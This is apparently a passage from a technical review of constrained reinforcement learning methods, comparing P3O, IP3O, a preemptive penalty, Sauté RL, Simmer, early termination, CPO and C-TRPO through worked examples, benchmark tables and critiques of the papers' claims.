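Zhang and colleagues tested P3O on two main tasks with five seeds each. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving around a wide circle but must stay within a narrow strip. PointGather is a version of the apples-and-bombs task in which bombs also reduce the reward. One baseline, FOCOPS, is a changed-update method.

| Method | AntCircle, limit 50: return / cost | PointGather, limit 0.5: return / cost |
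|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 / 46.2 | 4.57 / 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5 / 57.7 | 3.11 / 0.73 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 / 27.7 | 3.49 / 0.48 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 / 34.5 | 3.14 / 0.51 |

P3O had the highest return on both tasks. On AntCircle, its return was 18% higher than CPO's, 34% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's and 9% higher than FOCOPS's. Zhang and colleagues report smaller leads over CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, apparently because they divided by P3O's return instead of the baseline's. On PointGather, P3O's mean cost exceeded the limit by much less than the uncertainty of 0.10.

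P3O's costs are also close to the limits, as expected from an exact penalty. PPO-Lagrangian used only 55% of its allowance on AntCircle, which suggests its multiplier was still too high at the end of training. It used an initial multiplier of 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, and other settings might have narrowed the gap. P3O can do well with one untuned constant, which is a practical advantage, but two tasks are too few to establish that it is the better method.

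P3O met both limits in a navigation task that allowed 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars. When the researchers included only one of the two penalties, the agent met the corresponding limit and broke the other.

### Acting before the limit

P3O has no effect on the policy until the estimated cost exceeds the limit. In 2025, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey smoothed the corner at the limit in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, IP3O, keeps the penalty weight constant at $\eta$ above the limit but reduces it to $\eta\,e^{-(d - J_c)/\alpha}$ below. They claim that the solution is still exact if $\eta$ is at least the optimal multiplier. The two-speed example contradicts this. With $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty weight reaches 0.6 at $p = 0.149$, where the return is 0.489 instead of 0.52.

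*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a barrier below the limit with a linear penalty above it. The method is called PCPO, an abbreviation also used for an unrelated method from 2020. The penalty's slope with respect to $J_c$ is $1/(\tau(d - J_c))$, as in IPO, until it reaches $\tau$ at a distance of $1/\tau^2$ below the limit. The slope then stays at $\tau$, so the objective is defined for infeasible policies too. This means $\tau$ sets both the loss of return and the maximum slope, and it has to exceed the optimal multiplier, like $\kappa$ in P3O.

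The table compares the prices in the two-speed example at four levels of cost:

| Method | 0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.3 | Final $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, $w = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IPO, $t = 20$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5 | undefined | 0.117 |
| P3O, $\kappa = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| IP3O, $\eta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.149 |
| Preemptive penalty, $\tau = 20$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 0.117 |

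The method also includes a bonus for exploring near the limit, which the last row leaves out. The bonus grows with the absolute value of an action's cost advantage, so it doesn't distinguish actions that raise the cost from actions that lower it. At $p = 0.117$, the cost advantage is 0.88 for "fast" and $-0.12$ for "slow", so the more dangerous action gets the larger bonus. Yang and colleagues say the bonus does not reward unsafe behaviour, but that claim is hard to reconcile with their formula.

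They motivate the method by arguing that Lagrangian methods apply no penalty until a violation occurs. This describes P3O better than PPO-Lagrangian, whose multiplier, once it has risen, usually stays positive even when the cost is below the limit. They also state that, from any starting policy, their method has fewer total violations than Lagrangian methods, by a margin that grows without bound. This can't be true in general. In the two-speed example, PID-Lagrangian's oscillations die out and its total excess cost stays finite, so no method could beat it by an unlimited amount.

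The experimental evidence is better. Yang and colleagues trained four simulated robots under speed limits, using six seeds. They set each cost limit to half the cost an unconstrained TRPO agent incurred. Their baselines included EPO, a method in which a network sets the penalty.

| Task and limit | IPO: return / cost | EPO: return / cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: return / cost | Preemptive penalty: return / cost |
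|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1,096 / 247 | 1,119 / 218 | 1,307 / 259 | 1,342 / 239 |
| Walker, 333 | 3,138 / 344 | 2,672 / 318 | 2,785 / 295 | 3,572 / 313 |
| Ant, 465 | 3,966 / 505 | 2,975 / 442 | 3,444 / 467 | 3,752 / 449 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3,835 / 476 | 2,680 / 429 | 3,303 / 515 | 3,747 / 432 |

Only the preemptive penalty and EPO stayed within the limit on all four tasks, and the preemptive penalty had much higher returns than EPO. On each task, the preemptive penalty also had the highest return of the methods that stayed within the limit. Some of these leads are uncertain, such as the one on Hopper, where its return was $1{,}342 \pm 59$ and TRPO-Lagrangian's was $1{,}307 \pm 164$.

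It is less clear that the new method does better because it acts early. IPO's barrier also acts before the limit is reached, yet IPO exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks. The new method differs from IPO in its straight-line extension, its exploration bonus and its TRPO-style update, and any of these could explain the better result. Yang and colleagues cite its lead over TRPO-Lagrangian as evidence for the preemptive penalty, but those two methods differ in the bonus as well as the penalty.

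Speed limits are also an easy test for a barrier because a robot that has not yet learned to run is unlikely to exceed them, so training probably starts within the limit. In a task like Point-Gather, an untrained agent is already far above the limit, so the penalty can't prevent the first violations, however early it starts to rise.

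## Sauté RL: the remaining budget as part of the state

The Lagrangian, barrier and penalty methods mostly limit the average cost over many episodes, so a harmless episode can make up for a dangerous one. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) sets a limit that every episode has to meet. It leaves PPO, TRPO or SAC unchanged and changes the problem the algorithm has to solve. The agent observes how much of its cost budget remains, and it loses its reward once it exceeds that budget. "Sauté" is short for "safety augmented".

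### The altered problem

Each episode starts with a budget of $z_0 = d$, and each step's cost $c_t$ reduces it:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, which Sootla and colleagues used in their experiments, $z$ is the limit minus the cost so far. For example, after ten unsafe steps under a limit of 25, $z = 15$. With $\gamma$ below 1, later costs count less, and dividing by $\gamma$ rescales the remaining budget so that the same update works at every step.

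The policy and the critic receive $z$ as an extra input, and the reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0,\end{cases}$$

where the designer chooses $n$. Costs are never negative, so an overspent budget cannot recover, and the penalty continues until the episode ends.

A wrapper, code between the simulator and the learning algorithm, can do all of this without a multiplier or a cost critic. One difference between the wrapper in OmniSafe (2023) and the published formula is that the wrapper subtracts the current step's cost before checking the budget. The formula applies the penalty only from the next step, so overspending on the last step of an episode has no consequence.

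OmniSafe also requires a $\gamma$ below 1, and it converts the limit as if costs were spread evenly over the episode. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes a discounted budget of 15.8. An agent could then take 42 unsafe steps at the end of an episode without exceeding the budget, but only 15 at the beginning.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the penalty $n$ is infinite. Sootla and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy for the altered problem has a finite expected return, it keeps the cost within the budget with probability 1 ("almost surely"), and no other policy that does so has a higher expected return. This is because any positive chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected return minus infinity, and for policies that never exceed it, the altered reward equals the original one.

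No algorithm can train with an infinite penalty, so a second theorem covers finite ones. Under mild assumptions, such as bounded rewards, the altered problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose best policy depends only on the state and $z$. As $n$ grows, the best achievable value converges to that of the infinite-penalty problem. This doesn't guarantee that the best policy for any particular $n$ is safe. Both theorems also concern optimal policies, which a trained network may not reach. Wachi and colleagues therefore list Sauté as safe after convergence but not during training.

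### How much the stricter limit costs

In the two-speed example, a single "fast" action costs 1 and the budget is 0.2, so $z$ drops to $-0.8$. If the wrapper checks the budget after the action, as OmniSafe's does, the expected score is $0.4(1-p) - np$. The best policy is then $p = 0$ for any $n \ge 0$, with a return of 0.4, compared with 0.52 under the average constraint.

The gap between the two kinds of limit can be much larger. Suppose "fast" causes a cost of 1 one time in 100. Going fast every time then has an average cost of 0.01, so the average constraint allows it, and the return is 1. The almost-sure constraint still allows only "slow", with a return of 0.4.

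The same variation shows why a finite penalty can fail. "Fast" now has an expected score of $0.99 - 0.01n$, which is better than 0.4 whenever $n$ is below 59. At $n = 50$, the best policy goes fast every time and overspends in 1% of episodes. If the accident happened one time in 1,000, $n$ would have to be at least 599 to remove the advantage of going fast.

In longer episodes, the stricter limit may not reduce the return. Suppose the agent makes ten choices with a total budget of 2, and "fast" always has a cost of 1, as before. An agent that observes $z$ can go fast exactly twice and earn $2 + 8\times 0.4 = 5.2$, which is also the best return under an average limit of 2. A policy that goes fast with probability 0.2 at every step has the same average return and cost, but it exceeds the budget in 32% of episodes.

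### Experiments

Sootla and colleagues first applied the wrapper to PPO, TRPO and SAC on a pendulum that has to swing up while avoiding a range of angles, with a budget of 30. They tested five seeds of each algorithm on 100 episodes per seed, and no episode went over the budget. The Lagrangian versions and CPO each went over it in some episodes. This is good evidence that the wrapper works with different algorithms, though 500 episodes without a violation can't establish that the probability of staying within the budget is 1. A violation rate of 0.6% would still produce 500 such episodes about one time in 20.

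On a double pendulum, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO met the limit on average cost by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so costs varied widely between episodes. TRPO with Sauté performed best overall.

The experiments also included a Safety Gym task in which a robot must reach a goal near one large hazard. The table shows results from training episodes under a limit of 20. The CVaR version limits the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes.

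| Method | Point: return | Point: mean cost / 99th percentile | Car: return | Car: mean cost / 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2.89 | 16.2 / 55.1 | 2.96 | 19.9 / 68.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.2 / 55.1 | 2.91 | 16.7 / 64.1 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2.90 | 18.2 / 59.8 | 2.91 | 13.7 / 83.0 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 2.90 | 0.9 / 33.0 | 2.72 | 1.0 / 39.0 |
| TRPO with Sauté | 2.77 | 0.2 / 0 | 2.81 | 0.2 / 0 |

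Sauté removed almost all of the high-cost episodes, and its return was only 3% to 6% lower than TRPO-Lagrangian's. But the comparison is a weak test of the average-cost methods, because Sootla and colleagues set the limit near plain TRPO's average cost. Plain TRPO already met the limit, so a Lagrangian method had almost nothing to correct.

Sauté wasn't perfectly safe either. For the Car robot, the unrounded mean cost was 0.22 and at least 99% of episodes had no cost, so the rest must have averaged about 22 or more, which is over the limit.

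### Changing the budget after training

Because the limit is only the starting value of $z$, a designer can change it without retraining. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60, then tested them with starting budgets of 40 and 80. These policies performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few episodes that exceeded the budget. Of the two, 80 is the harder test because training never included a remaining budget above 60.

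Policies trained with a random budget between 5 and 100 each episode stayed within the new limits more reliably. This is an advantage over PPO-Lagrangian, which learns a policy for one limit at a time.

The extra input also matters when the limit stays fixed. When Sootla and colleagues removed $z$ from the double pendulum's state but kept the penalty, the policy left much of its budget unused and did considerably worse at the task. Removing $z$ made little difference on the single pendulum, because those episodes all started in nearly the same position and the remaining budget at each moment was similar across episodes.

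### Learning from the penalty

One constraint enlarges the state only slightly, from 46 inputs to 47 for the Point robot. But each further constraint adds another input, and the agent has to learn how to behave at every level of remaining budget. Sootla and colleagues did not test several constraints at once.

The penalty is probably the bigger difficulty. A cost has no effect on the reward until the budget runs out, and after that every action earns the same $-n$. The agent has to work out which much earlier actions caused the penalty, and the rest of the episode contains no information about the task. In OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a set of benchmark results at a limit of 25, plain PPO had a cost of 374 per episode on CarButton1. If the costs were evenly spread, an agent that behaved like this would use up its budget after about 67 of the 1,000 steps, and the other 93% of its experience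 would be useless for learning to press buttons.

The value of $n$ also affects learning. With TRPO on the double pendulum and a budget of 40, the results were:

| Penalty $n$ | Mean return | 95th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 39.5 |

The results were only mildly sensitive to the penalty here. Even a penalty of 0 mostly worked, presumably because the agent still lost all the reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode. The two largest penalties produced more outliers in both cost and return, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. With $n = 100{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic has to predict values as low as $-10$ million and still distinguish returns that differ by a few points.

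Sootla and colleagues found the method harder to use in Safety Gym because the rewards per step there are close to zero. Where ordinary rewards can be negative, replacing them with 0 when the agent exceeds its safety budget may even reward it for doing so.

### Simmer: starting with a smaller budget

Sauté doesn't prevent violations during training. In the follow-up paper *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) noticed that smaller budgets led to smaller bursts of cost early on. Their method, Simmer, therefore starts with a small budget and raises it towards the real limit.

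One version follows a planned schedule and corrects it with a proportional-integral controller, which lowers the budget when the observed cost is above the plan. The other learns by trial and error whether to raise, lower or keep the budget. It earns a reward of 2 for lowering the budget after a clear violation or raising it when the cost is well below the current level. On the pendulum, both versions had fewer violations during training than Sauté with PPO, but both still had an initial burst of them.

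They also combined Simmer with PID-Lagrangian, which limits average cost, on six Safety Gym tasks. The budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The cost per step over training was 22% to 30% lower than with PID-Lagrangian at a constant budget of 25. The final return was lower on four tasks and higher on two.

Most of this reduction follows from the schedule. If the four stages are equally long, the average budget is 17.5, or 0.0175 per step. The measured rates on five of the six tasks were close to this, between 0.0177 and 0.0183. The agent caused less harm because it had a stricter limit for most of training, and there is no sign that it explored more cleverly. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs more data because it learns a series of policies instead of one.

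They also argue that policies under an average limit often need to observe $z$. In their example, two routes through a hazard are each safe, but they cross, and switching routes at the crossing would break the limit, so the agent has to know which route it took. This argument is convincing for a limit on every episode, but under an average limit, a randomized policy without memory can in theory usually match the expected reward and cost of one with memory. Observing $z$ still made Lagrangian training steadier in their experiments, perhaps because it gives the critic a running measure of how close the episode is to a violation.

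Both methods assume that the budget resets at the start of each episode. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends the idea to tasks that never end.

### Ending the episode instead

Another option is to end the episode as soon as the total cost exceeds the limit and give a final reward $r_e$, as Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) do in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. They prove that, for deterministic policies in deterministic environments, the best policy is the same as for the original constrained problem if $r_e$ is low enough. The result doesn't extend to stochastic policies, since early termination leads to $p = 0$ instead of $p = 0.2$ in the two-speed example.

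Ending an episode when the budget runs out avoids useless steps, but an untrained agent that keeps ending its episodes early sees little beyond its starting area. Sun and colleagues addressed this by giving TD3, an off-policy algorithm, a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps. In a maze with lava, their agent succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on an easy level and 8 of 10 on a hard one, compared with 3 and 1 for PPO-Lagrangian.

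The final reward $r_e$ has to be low enough that ending an episode early doesn't score better than continuing. Each step in the maze gives a reward of $-0.1$ and an episode lasts 32 steps, so an agent that wanders without finding the goal scores $-3.2$. With $r_e = -1$, walking straight into the lava could score better. Sun and colleagues used $-10$ in the maze and $-1$ elsewhere, and found that lower values of $r_e$ made agents more cautious.

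For tasks with a positive budget, they usually set the budget to zero and ended the episode at the first cost. On a car navigation task, this gave a higher reward and a lower cost than tracking the budget. They point out that this approach fails when the agent has to use some of its budget, for example when it starts inside a ring of hazards and the goal is outside.

OmniSafe's benchmark includes both approaches with PPO. The table gives return and cost after 10 million steps:

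| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | Sauté | Early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,946 / 3.4 | 2,901 / 16.2 | 2,447 / 3.5 |
| PointGoal1 | 13.0 / 25.8 | 7.1 / 20.0 | 16.0 / 19.2 |
| PointButton1 | 4.6 / 20.8 | −1.5 / 22.6 | 7.5 / 24.3 |
| CarButton1 | 0.3 / 55.5 | −1.7 / 51.9 | 4.5 / 25.0 |

Sauté did well on the speed-limit tasks, where its mean cost was below 25 for all six robots. Its return was negative on all four button tasks, as one would expect if the agent spent most of training with an exhausted budget. Its mean cost on CarButton1 was 51.9, which exceeds even the average limit, so the almost-sure guarantee has no practical value there. Simmer also had negative returns on every button task.

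Early termination looks best on the three navigation tasks in the table, but its costs aren't comparable with those of the other methods. On five of the benchmark's eight navigation tasks, its cost was exactly 25.00 with a standard deviation of zero, so the environment must have stopped the agent at the limit in every test episode. The agent hadn't learned to stay within its budget. Early termination is useful if the real system can also stop safely at any moment, as a slow warehouse robot often can, unlike a car on a motorway.

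## Constrained Policy Optimization: the constraint inside the TRPO step

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) changes how TRPO computes each step, without changing the reward or the state. It picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those in the trust region whose predicted cost is within the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Joshua Achiam, David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel, aimed for every policy during training to meet the limit or come close, whereas Lagrangian methods aim for a final policy that meets it. This matters most when a robot learns on real hardware.

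### How much one update can change the cost

CPO has to predict a policy's cost before running it. It starts from the identity that TRPO uses for reward, applied to cost:

$$J_c(\pi') = J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi'$ is the new one, and $d^{\pi'}$ measures how often the new policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. Like TRPO, CPO replaces the unknown $d^{\pi'}$ with $d^{\pi}$, the same measure for the current policy.

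The error from this replacement depends on how far the visits shift and on how much the shift can matter. For the second part, let $\varepsilon_c$ be the largest average cost advantage, in absolute size, that the new policy's actions have in any state. For the first part, Achiam and colleagues prove that the shift is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation distance between the policies. This distance, $D_{\text{TV}}$, is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a single different action can put the agent on a different path for the rest of the episode. Together these give

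$$J_c(\pi') \le J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{\text{TV}}\big].$$

The same argument gives a lower bound on the new policy's reward, with a minus sign before the last term. Pinsker's inequality then lets us replace the average $D_{\text{TV}}$ with the square root of half the average KL divergence.

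The bound also closes a gap in the theory of TRPO because it depends only on the average KL divergence, which TRPO limits.

An algorithm could use these bounds directly, by charging every candidate policy for its distance from the current one in both the reward and the cost. If the first policy were feasible, all later ones would be too, and the reward would never fall. But the steps would be tiny, as with TRPO's original bound, so CPO uses a trust region instead:

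$$\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb E\big[A_r(s,a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{\text{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi) \le \delta,$$

where both expectations use the current policy's states and the new policy's actions. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on this problem.

### Solving for the step

For a neural network, CPO approximates the reward and cost by straight lines and the KL divergence by a quadratic. With $x$ for the change in weights, the problem becomes

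$$\max_x\ g^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12 x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, $c = J_c(\pi) - d$ is the current excess over the limit, and $H$ is the Fisher matrix that TRPO uses. The solution has the form

$$x = \frac{1}{\nu}\,H^{-1}(g - \lambda b),$$

with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the cost limit and a multiplier $\nu$ for the KL limit. The direction is the one TRPO-Lagrangian would take with the price $\lambda$. The difference is that CPO calculates $\lambda$ afresh at every update.

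With one constraint, no iterative search for the multipliers is necessary. Let $q = g^\top H^{-1}g$, $r = g^\top H^{-1}b$ and $s = b^\top H^{-1}b$. If both limits are binding, substituting $x$ into them gives

$$\nu = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - c^2/s}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r + \nu c}{s}.$$

(The paper swaps the letters $\lambda$ and $\nu$, and its appendix leaves out the ½ in the KL limit, so its formulas have $\delta$ in place of $2\delta$.)

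The quantity $c^2/(2s)$ is the KL divergence of the shortest step to the boundary where predicted cost equals the limit. Comparing it with $\delta$ shows whether the boundary is within reach. Each update goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy, and estimate $g$, $b$, $H$ and $c$ from the batch.
2. Find $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ with the conjugate gradient method.
3. If the policy is feasible and the boundary is out of reach, take the ordinary TRPO step.
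4. If the boundary is within reach, solve for the two multipliers. If the TRPO step would already respect the limit, $\lambda$ is zero.
5. If the policy is infeasible and the boundary is out of reach, take a recovery step, $x = -\sqrt{2\delta/s}\;H^{-1}b$, which reduces the cost as fast as the trust region allows and ignores the reward.
6. Shrink the step until it satisfies the limits without the straight-line and quadratic approximations.

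With several constraints, step 4 needs a small numerical optimisation with one variable per constraint and one for the KL limit. The original experiments used only one constraint.

### CPO in the two-speed example

Let the weight be $p$ itself, with $\delta = 0.01$. Then $g = 0.6$, $b = 1$ and $H = 1/(p(1-p))$, so the trust region extends $\sqrt{0.02\,p(1-p)}$ to either side of $p$.

At $p = 0.18$, TRPO would move by 0.054, to 0.234. The boundary is 0.02 away, so CPO stops at $p = 0.20$, the best feasible policy. The KL limit isn't binding, so $\nu$ is zero, the cost limit alone determines the step, and $\lambda = r/s = 0.6$. This is the optimal multiplier, which PPO-Lagrangian kept oscillating around. CPO finds this value in one update because it calculates the multiplier from the gradients instead of adding up past violations.

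At $p = 0.5$, the excess is 0.3 but the trust region extends only 0.07. No step inside it satisfies the constraint, so CPO takes a recovery step to about 0.43. Three more recovery steps bring $p$ to 0.36, 0.29 and 0.23, and the fifth update reaches the boundary at 0.20. A policy that starts well outside the limit therefore stays outside for several updates, even with perfect estimates.

### What the guarantee is worth

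If a feasible step exists and CPO solves the trust-region problem exactly, the predicted cost is at most $d$. The bound on the prediction error then gives

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_c = 1$, the last term is about 1,400, far above a limit of 25. It also exceeds the largest possible discounted total cost, which is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ if the cost at each step is 0 or 1. With the original experiments' discount factor of 0.995, the term is about 5,600.

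A smaller $\varepsilon_c$ would reduce the possible excess. It is usually below 1, because the new policy mostly chooses the same actions as the old one and the old policy's average advantage is zero. But keeping the possible excess below 2.5, roughly the discounted equivalent of 25, would require $\varepsilon_c$ to be below 0.002 in every state.

The bound does show that a trust region a quarter the size halves the possible excess, and that a longer horizon increases it quickly. Lagrangian methods have no such bound for individual updates. Still, the paper's claim that CPO "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training" is too strong, and the evidence for CPO's safety has to come from experiments.

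### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues trained agents on two tasks, Circle (running in a circle) and Gather (collecting apples), which later papers also used to test IPO and P3O. They trained a point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks and a humanoid on Circle only, with 5 seeds for the point mass and 10 for the others.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" also adds a safety margin to the cost. The margin is the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, as predicted by a small trained network. Since the enlarged cost is never below the real one, a policy that keeps it within the limit also satisfies the real constraint. The paper uses this predictor in every task except Point-Gather, where episodes last only 15 steps.

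The baseline, primal-dual optimization (PDO), was a Lagrangian method with the same trust-region step and line search as CPO. It updated $\lambda$ by the plain gradient rule with a learning rate of 0.01, which worked better than 0.001.

CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in all five environments and kept it there, tracking the limit almost exactly on the two point-mass tasks. PDO usually met the limit by the end but often over- or undercorrected on the way. On Ant-Circle, PDO looked safe until around update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost jumped faster than $\lambda$ could rise. Starting PDO with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ kept the point mass safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

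A fixed penalty did worse. On Ant-Circle, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the agents never learned to earn reward.

This is good evidence that recalculating the multiplier avoids the lag of a slowly learned one. It is weaker evidence about safety, because in four of the five environments the main comparison measured the enlarged cost rather than the real cost. But in a separate test of the real cost, CPO nearly met the limit without the failure predictor, and the margin added by the predictor almost completely made up for CPO's errors.

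### Why CPO exceeded the limit in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues blame CPO's violations in Safety Gym on approximation errors and infer that these environments are harder than the earlier ones. They don't identify which approximation failed.

Noise in the measured cost is one source of error, and it matters because CPO aims exactly at the limit. For the Point and Car robots, a batch contains only 30 episodes. If the two-speed policy is at $p = 0.2$, an average batch has 6 "fast" episodes, but about one batch in eight has 3 or fewer. With 3, the measured cost is 0.1, which is well below the limit, so CPO moves to $p = 0.257$. With 9, the measured cost is 0.3, and a recovery step lowers $p$ to 0.143. Such noise makes the cost swing around the limit, but it does not explain a final cost that stays far above it.

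Linearisation adds a smaller error, and the line search can detect some of it. If the weight in the two-speed example is the log-odds of "fast" instead of $p$, the step from 0.18 that should end at 0.2 ends at 0.2009, because the cost is a curved function of the weight. The line search checks the predicted cost without the straight-line approximation, so it detects the excess and shortens the step. In longer tasks, however, that prediction still relies on the old policy's states and an imperfect cost critic, and the line search cannot detect the errors they introduce.

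*SB-TRPO* (2025) compared predicted with measured changes for its own trust-region method. The predicted cost improvements were accurate, but the predicted KL divergence was too high, which makes steps shorter than necessary. This is slight evidence that the linear and quadratic approximations are not the main problem in CPO, although the two methods differ.

A persistent error in the size of the cost gradient could do more damage. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues substantially overestimated the cost gradient for the larger robots when they used one setting of the advantage estimator, and CPO took unsafe steps.

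Suppose the estimate of $b$ is ten times too large. A step that should remove the whole excess then removes only a tenth of it, and CPO uses the rest of the trust region to increase reward. If that part of the step raises the cost by 6 each time in ways the linear model doesn't capture, the excess settles at 60, because removing a tenth of that cancels the increase.

A Lagrangian method that uses the measured cost can correct such an error over time, as in the SAC-Lagrangian example. CPO discards its multiplier after each update, which lets it react without delay but also means it can repeat the same error every time. This is probably the main reason the Lagrangian methods handled similar approximation errors better, though nobody has tested this directly.

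CPO may also underestimate costs, a known problem in SAC-Lagrangian. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* applies its remedy to CPO as well.

### Reconciling the two results

The 2017 set-up favoured CPO more than Safety Gym did. Ray and colleagues left out the failure predictor, which had given CPO a safety margin, and Safety Gym's random layouts make costs harder to predict.

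The number of episodes per batch also changed, from over 3,300 in Point-Gather and at least 750 in Point-Circle to 30 or 60 in Safety Gym. If episodes vary by the same amount, an average over 30 has about ten times the error of an average over 3,300. This fits the finding that CPO tracked the limit best with the point mass. But the number of episodes can't be the whole explanation, because CPO also did well on Humanoid-Circle with 50 per batch.

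Achiam concluded that Safety Gym had shown the limits of CPO, and moved on to PID-Lagrangian methods. A more recent comparison suggests a less harsh judgment of CPO. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) trained CPO and nine other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 10 million steps each. They also measured cost regret, the sum of the excess cost over all updates.

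CPO's cost regret was lower than that of PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on all eight tasks, as the 2017 paper would predict. But CPO's final cost exceeded the usual limit of 25 on five tasks, while TRPO-Lagrangian's did so on only one. On the three tasks most like those in the 2019 study, CPO finished 13% to 34% above the limit, a much smaller violation than in that study. The ranking during training was the reverse of the 2019 ranking, so implementation and tuning probably matter about as much as the choice between CPO and a Lagrangian method.

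### C-TRPO: a trust region that stops at the limit

The cost limit doesn't affect a CPO step until the trust region reaches it. Milosevic and colleagues propose Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), which measures distance so that a step towards the limit counts as longer the closer the policy is to it. With a fixed trust-region radius, the longest allowed step towards the limit therefore gets shorter as the policy approaches it, while steps that don't change the cost can be as long as before.

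Let $m = d - J_c(\pi)$ be the remaining slack and $u$ the predicted change in cost. C-TRPO replaces the KL divergence with

$$\bar D_{\text{KL}} + \beta\,\big[\phi(m-u) - \phi(m) + \phi'(m)\,u\big],$$

and treats any policy whose predicted cost exceeds the limit as infinitely far away. The function $\phi$ is convex and infinitely steep at zero slack, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. Milosevic and colleagues use $\phi(m) = m\log m$ and $\beta = 1$. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the update approaches CPO's.

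In practice the algorithm approximates the new distance by a quadratic, which replaces TRPO's matrix $H$ with $H + \beta\,\phi''(m)\,b\,b^\top$. It can then take an ordinary TRPO step without solving for a cost multiplier. In the two-speed example, $\phi''(m) = 1/m$, and one update gives:

| Starting $p$ | TRPO | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.131 |
| 0.18 | 0.234 | 0.200 | 0.199 |
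| 0.50 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.429 |

C-TRPO already takes a smaller step at $p = 0.10$, where CPO still takes the full TRPO step. From $p = 0.50$, both take the same recovery step, because C-TRPO's new distance is defined only for feasible policies.

C-TRPO stays in recovery until the cost is below 80% of the limit. Without this rule, it can get stuck at the boundary. In the example, recovery lowers $p$ from 0.50 to 0.115 before the algorithm optimizes reward again.

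IPO also uses a barrier but puts it in the objective, so its policy stops at $p = 0.117$ in the two-speed example. C-TRPO's barrier affects only how fast the policy moves, so the best policy is still $p = 0.2$.

Milosevic and colleagues prove that under this approach, with infinitely small steps and exact gradients, a policy that starts strictly within the limit never leaves it, and its return converges to the best feasible return. The proofs cover finite problems with policy classes that can represent every policy.

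For real updates, the guarantee is much like CPO's. The worst-case error has the same form, but with $\delta$ reduced by the part of the distance that comes from the barrier. If the barrier accounts for three-quarters of $\delta$, the worst-case error of 1,400 in the earlier calculation falls to 700, which is still too large to be useful.

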